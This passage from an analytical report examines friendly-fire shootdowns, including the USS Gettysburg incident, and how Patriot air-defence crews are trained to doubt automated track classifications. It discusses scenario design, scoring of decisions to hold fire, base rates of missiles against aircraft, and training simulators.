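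Mode 5, a newer encrypted form of IFF, has also replaced the unreliable Mode 4. There is little public evidence of how well it works with Patriot, but an investigation of an incident at sea shows that a friendly aircraft can still be at risk when the defender's equipment fails to display the aircraft's reply.

### USS Gettysburg

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two American F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet after both crew members had ejected. The second missed the other jet by one or two plane-lengths. Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking the ships with drones and cruise missiles, and the *Gettysburg*'s crew mistook the jets for cruise missiles.

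The Army had copied its fire coordination centre from ships like the *Gettysburg*. The ship's combat information centre had far more people and equipment than a Patriot van, but the crew still made a similar mistake.

Some of the equipment had been failing for weeks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes an IFF system that sometimes showed out-of-date replies or no Mode 5 replies. The data link between ships and aircraft had also failed repeatedly, including for about three hours that evening. The people on watch did not know that the IFF was faulty, so they had no reason to discount a missing reply.

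According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), observers on the cruiser also mistakenly believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, and the system labelled the two jets "unknown". A crew that believes no friendly aircraft are flying will see almost any approaching track as hostile. Patriot crews in 2003 at least knew that friendly aircraft were around them.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists among the causes too few opportunities for the cruiser *Gettysburg* to train with the rest of the group, a lack of cohesion, and the cruiser crew's failure to challenge mistakes forcefully. The *Gettysburg* had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. One official complained that the group's joint training had been too short to try something, see it fail and try again, so they had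 just worked down a list. The unit that prepared for the 2006 Patriot test had similarly completed its events without reaching the required performance.

Investigators still held the captain responsible, concluding that the decision to fire was wrong given the information available. The Navy relieved the captain of command the following month. It has since spent more than $55 million to fix faults in the Aegis system, including the IFF problem, which also affected other ships. It has also started 15 training initiatives, though TWZ reports no results from them.

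The loss of three American F-15Es to Kuwaiti fire in March 2026 is a weaker parallel. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) says it happened during an attack that included Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, a mix that would test any air defence crew. But TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* relays a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti fighter, not a ground battery, fired the shots.

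## Changes to crew training after 2003

The Defense Science Board wanted crews to face "unbriefed surprises", practice events that nobody has told them to expect. Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory agreed, but warned that the Army could follow this advice exactly and still gain little from it.

### Why replaying 2003 is not enough

The easiest surprises to write into a training scenario are those that have already happened, such as a returning jet that the computer labels as a missile. Hawley and Mares warn that including the errors of 2003 isn't sufficient. Those errors belong to a larger class, and the next war will bring others, some similar and some different. A crew that has practised on a silent Tornado may learn to recognise that case but still trust the computer about everything else.

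Hawley and colleagues take part of their explanation from the engineer Jens Rasmussen: "What was abnormal becomes routine." Once a strange event enters the training programme, crews practise it until it becomes a known fault with a known response. Rasmussen also pointed out that trainers can't simulate a fault that nobody has discovered.

The psychologist Gary Klein's account of fast decisions, which Hawley and Mares adopt, helps explain why training on a narrow set of scenarios is risky. Experts under time pressure usually recognize a familiar pattern from a few cues and recall actions that worked before, rather than listing and weighing their options. They then imagine what those actions would lead to, which requires a good understanding of how the system works. If every fast, descending track in training was a missile, the crew will recognize such a track as a missile, and the familiar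 action will be to fire. One replay of the Tornado incident adds a second pattern, but it doesn't teach the crew why the computer went wrong.

The fault behind the 2003 cases can recur, so crews should know those cases. Hawley and Mares object only to training that covers nothing else. They want crews to master clear-cut battles first and then face increasingly unfamiliar ones, with an expert explaining each mistake soon after it happens.

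Training crews to adapt means letting them fail. Hawley and colleagues cite Klein and Pierce, who coined the word "experiosclerosis" for crews that think they are ready for combat because they are good at the routines. Klein and Pierce believed that most crews could learn to adapt but that most would not. Hawley and colleagues blame this on short training, poor training and a lack of motivation.

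### From a job analysis to a scenario

Hawley and Mares recommend a cycle for designing scenarios, which they adapted from earlier research on training for decisions under stress:

1. **Job analysis.** Designers cover what operators have to think about as well as what they do.
2. **Skills.** They list the skills the job requires and set learning objectives for each.
3. **Scripted events.** They write events that call for those skills. A crew can't practise doubting a label unless the scenario contains a doubtful one.
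4. **Measures and standards.** A measure lets an observer decide whether the crew did something, and a standard defines what counts as doing it well enough. Designers set both for individual tasks and then for the whole job.
5. **Diagnosis.** If the crew falls short, the instructor finds out why.
6. **Feedback.** The instructor explains the problem promptly, and the crew repeats the part that went wrong.

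The following example is based on the Tornado case, as Hawley and Mares don't work through one. Suppose a jet is returning to an air base behind a Patriot battery and its IFF has failed without the pilot's knowledge. As it descends, the computer relabels it as an anti-radiation missile. A real missile would reach the radar in 60 seconds, and an interceptor would need 15 seconds to meet it, so the crew has 45 seconds to decide.

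The job analysis should describe the task as deciding whether the track is a missile. Describing it as "engaging an anti-radiation missile" assumes that the track is a missile, which the crew still has to determine.

The crew should begin with the request that takes longest to answer, then make the checks it can do at its own consoles:

1. The tactical control officer announces the latest moment to launch. The communications operator asks the battalion and the nearest battery what they see at that position.
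2. The officer repeats the IFF query in every mode for which the battery has codes. A valid reply settles the matter, but silence does not.
3. The tactical control assistant checks the track's history. If the display showed it as an aircraft a minute ago, the new label is suspect.
4. The assistant reads out its speed, height and heading. An anti-radiation missile would normally be much faster than a jet on its way to land, and it would keep heading for the radar.
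5. The officer compares the track with the airspace order and the threat briefing. Does a return route pass here, and does the enemy have an aircraft that could have launched such a missile?
6. The crew watches for a change in the flight path until the deadline. The officer then announces a decision and the reason for it.

This order isn't Army doctrine, and experienced operators might rearrange it. Some crews may also be too slow to finish, which is useful to find out in training.

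After a few runs, the checks could become another rote drill. The designer can prevent this by keeping the opening the same and changing the underlying situation. In one version, the track is a real missile. In another, the aircraft's IFF works but the battery's own equipment has failed. In a third, a neighbouring battery confirms the missile because it has received the same bad data. The voice link might also fail, so no answer comes before the deadline.

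### How to score a crew that holds fire

When a crew holds fire, the examiner has no launch or destroyed target to count. The score sheet therefore has to include holding fire as a decision, and separate crews that held fire for a good reason from those that ran out of time.

| What the crew does | If the track is a friendly jet | If the track is a missile |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the checks and announces a hold | Pass | Fail; review the evidence that misled the crew |
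| Makes the checks and fires | Fail; review the evidence that misled the crew | Pass |
| Fires without checking | Fail | Fail on judgement, although the missile is destroyed |
| Lets the deadline pass without deciding | Fail on judgement, although the jet survives | Fail |

A crew that fires without checking fails even if it destroys a missile, because with the same habit it would shoot down the jet in the next run. This standard suits the scenario because the crew has time to check, but it would be wrong for a mass attack by ballistic missiles, when firing at once may be the only sensible choice.

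The designer should also balance the runs between missiles and friendly jets. If every doubtful track turns out to be friendly, crews will learn to hold fire every time. With ten missiles and ten jets, a crew that always fires or never fires will be right in only ten of the 20 runs, so crews will have to tell the two apart to do better.

### Using the gunnery tables

Hawley and Mares thought that units could fit this training into existing gunnery programmes. Their example was the twelve-table programme of the 5th Battalion, 7th Air Defense Artillery Regiment, which repeats much the same sequence at each of its three levels:

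| Activity | Basic, for individuals | Intermediate, for crews | Advanced, for crews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving and setting up | I | VI, by day | X, by night |
| Preparing for action | II | — | — |
| Fighting an air battle | III | V | IX |
| Rehearsing for the test | — | VII | XI |
| Certification test | IV | VIII | XII |

After Table XII, soldiers begin "sustainment" training, which continues as long as they stay in the unit. They read manuals, attend tactical seminars and take refresher training.

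From Table V onward, crews also train under varying nuclear, biological and chemical conditions, which make familiar tasks harder. The battalion could have added uncertainty in the same way, for example by requiring crews to pass Table XII with a failed data link and a misclassified aircraft somewhere in the raid.

Writing soon after the rescripted user test of 2006, Hawley and Mares call the programme an excellent structure and propose no new tables. They want commanders to check the quality of the instructors, scenarios, standards and reviews, and to keep developing crews long after certification. They also insist that commanders not stretch a standard to get a crew through ("No rubber rulers!").

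Hawley and Mares also recommend borrowing crew resource management from aviation, which teaches people to divide the work, share what they know and back each other up. Army research on attack helicopters found that crew coordination training worked as well as keeping the same people together. That would be useful in a Patriot battery, where crews often break up as soldiers change jobs. But a helicopter crew differs from a Patriot crew, and Hawley and Mares suggest the training only as a possible substitute for stable crews.

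### How many aircraft to show for each missile

Designers also have to choose how many aircraft and missiles to put in a scenario. A realistic mix would give crews almost no practice against missiles. At the 2003 ratio of 41,000 friendly sorties to nine missiles, 50 missile engagements would come with about 228,000 sorties:

50 × 41,000 / 9 ≈ 227,800

During coalition air operations, Patriot engaged one missile every 80 hours on average. At that rate, fifty engagements would take 4,000 hours, or 500 eight-hour shifts, about two years of working days. If those hours were split into 45-minute scenarios, only about one in 107 would contain a missile. A single battery would encounter missiles even less often, because these figures cover the whole force.

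Designers therefore have to compress the battle, without letting a run of true alarms persuade crews that the computer is always right.

One remedy is to include some long, quiet watches in training. *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019) reports that Patriot operators typically work 12 to 24 hours at a time on deployment but rarely monitor the system for long periods beforehand, and concludes that vigilance is hard to train at home. A quiet watch would at least show crews how their attention fades, but it is an inefficient way to teach them to classify tracks. A crew that saw one doubtful track per eight-hour watch would need 400 hours to see 50, but could work through the same 50 as separate ten-minute problems in just over eight hours.

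Another remedy is to add false alarms to ordinary scenarios. The flight simulator experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gives some support for this, since volunteers caught far more of the computer's misses when its reliability varied. But too many false alarms could teach crews to ignore the computer. Hawley and colleagues cite research suggesting that automation with a reliability below about 75 per cent is worse than none. That figure doesn't come from Patriot, so designers can't use it to decide how many false alarms to add.

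Crews could also practise classification separately from fighting a battle. An instructor might show them a hundred labelled tracks, half of them missiles and half aircraft, and explain the answer after each one. The mix would be unrealistic, but this would do less harm if the instructor told crews that it did not represent a typical watch.

Crews would still need to know what mix to expect in war. Suppose they learn a check that 95 per cent of real missiles pass, along with 10 per cent of mislabelled jets. In practice with equal numbers of each, a track that passes has about a 90 per cent chance of being a missile. In a war with nine true alarms and 41 false ones, the chance is only 68 per cent:

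(9 × 0.95) / (9 × 0.95 + 41 × 0.10) ≈ 0.68

The crew is equally good at the check in both settings, but the chance that its result is right depends on the mix of missiles and aircraft. A short briefing on the expected mix could prevent a serious misreading, but it would need frequent updates because nobody knows the ratio for the next war in advance, and a missile launch warning can change the odds within minutes.

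The best use of limited time seems to be separate classification practice combined with such briefings, with an occasional quiet watch to test attention. This is a judgement, because no published trial has compared these remedies on Patriot crews. Hawley and colleagues listed training for unreliable automation as an unresolved research problem and doubted that even well-prepared operators would always know when to trust the computer.

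### New simulators

Simulators make it easier to vary scenarios, and the Army has tried several. *Reconfigurable tactical operations simulator (RTOS) operational demonstration in 5-52 Air Defense Artillery* (Hawley, 2007) documents a demonstration of one in the battalion that had shot down the F/A-18. Hawley's 2017 account of changes to Patriot training doesn't mention this simulator.

The Army's air defence school at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, began using another simulator, the Cognitive Air Defense Training System, in June 2012. *Simulator helps ADA students train for fight* (Sherman, 2012) reports that the Army linked it to the lessons of the 2003 war. Halldale's *Modernize the System* describes a PC-based tabletop trainer that reproduces Patriot's displays and controls on two touch screens. It can train several crews at once, and the Army has supplied it to deployed units as well as the school.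 Older Patriot trainers needed very large classrooms, so the new equipment removed one practical obstacle to regular practice, although crews can still use it to rehearse bad drills.

The Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer deals more directly with judgement. Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings built it for people new to the two main seats in the control van, as they describe in *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (2017). They asked experts about events that had forced the experts to make a decision, then placed similar events in a fictional mission set in the southeastern United States. The trainer contains no classified information and does not reproduce Patriot's real capabilities.

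The developers tried it with soldiers from an air defence brigade at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, who rated their own understanding and skills before and after the training. Their ratings improved in all 11 areas, but in five the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. People can feel more skilled without making better decisions, so these ratings don't show that the soldiers would shoot down fewer friendly aircraft. The trial suggests that crews can practise reasoning about tracks on an ordinary computer, without a full copy of the weapon.

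### What the Army changed, and how far it went

In 2017, Hawley credited the Army with accepting that Patriot is not always right. The earlier doctrine had been to trust the system without question, but instructors now encouraged trainees to question the computer's classifications and taught them how to check them.

The Army had also added incidents like those of 2003 to its training, which Hawley and Mares had warned would not be enough. Hawley thought most of the changes were additions to an old curriculum. The Army had not adopted the new methods and objectives that researchers recommended, and it had not substantially lengthened training in schools or units. Operators still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

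Graves and colleagues, who studied the training between 2014 and 2016, reported that the course for enlisted operators lasted 20 weeks, one week longer than the course Hawley and colleagues had described in 2006. New officers spent a little over 18 weeks on a basic course, but only part of it concerned Patriot, because most of them went to other kinds of unit. These figures support Hawley's view on schools, but they don't show how many hours crews practised after they reached their units.

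Some people received much more training. Warrant officers, usually chosen from experienced sergeants, took a 35-week course. Selected sergeants could take a difficult ten-week course for master gunners, which 72 per cent of students passed. But the researchers saw only lieutenants in the job of approving targets. Junior soldiers often sat beside them, and in one unit a private routinely served as the assistant, normally a sergeant's job.

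Batteries also relied on trainers who had other regular duties, many of them with little extra preparation. One was a specialist, a junior enlisted rank, who had a "knack for teaching" and served in a unit with frequent staff changes. Few people at that rank have seen enough unusual cases to coach others through them, though this soldier may have been excellent.

The certification exercises run by a specialist team from the Army's air and missile defence command were more encouraging. Before a deployment, battalions fought three or four simulated battles a day, each lasting 20 to 45 minutes. The team based the battles on the expected enemy and friendly forces, the local rules of engagement and the terrain. Some included failed communications or degraded equipment. Evaluators could add unexpected events at short notice and change later battles to work on a crew's weaknesses.

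These exercises addressed several failings from 2003. Crews no longer prepared only for generic threats, and they practised without full communications and faced events they had not been briefed on. But the battles were intense and compressed, so they could not reproduce a long, quiet watch. An exercise could last up to two weeks, yet even ten full days of four 45-minute battles would give a crew only 30 hours of practice. The exercises also came just before a deployment, which left little time to correct deep gaps in understanding.

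### What soldiers thought the problems were

Drzymala and colleagues asked 29 Patriot soldiers to rank eight problems by how much each could harm a mission, with eight as the worst. An incomplete understanding of how the system works had the highest average, 6.9. Automation bias averaged 3.0, near the bottom. Most soldiers said that the Army had stressed the consequences of this bias so heavily that they would not simply accept the computer's recommendation to fire.

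The low score for automation bias could mean that the new training worked, or that soldiers had learned the right answer to the question. Warrant officers, who usually know the system best, worried about automation bias more than the others. Crew members who don't understand why the computer makes mistakes may be willing to question it in principle but fail to notice when they should. The interviews can't show which explanation is right because they measured opinions, and the groups were too small for reliable comparisons.

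Soldiers also saw little difficulty in identifying tracks if everyone followed procedures, partly because several people check each identification. Those checks are less reassuring after the F/A-18 case, in which batteries and their battalion appeared to confirm the same mistake. Some soldiers dismissed confusion about operating modes because training covered it, while others thought it could still lead to friendly fire.

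Evaluators now looked at whether a crew avoided shooting down friendly aircraft, as well as whether it destroyed missiles and protected its assets. But a crew can achieve all these outcomes by luck, so Drzymala and colleagues proposed separate measures for the skills behind a decision. They also recommended teaching crews why the system behaves as it does, training them in crew coordination and having them discuss difficult scenarios away from the console.

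The 15 operators in the study averaged 2.9 years' experience with Patriot, and the trainers averaged 13 years. To reach Norman's 5,000 hours in 2.9 years, an operator would need about 33 hours of relevant training and practice every week, on top of maintenance, moving equipment and other military duties. Many operators said they had learned most about the system by studying it themselves on deployment, when they finally had the time and access.
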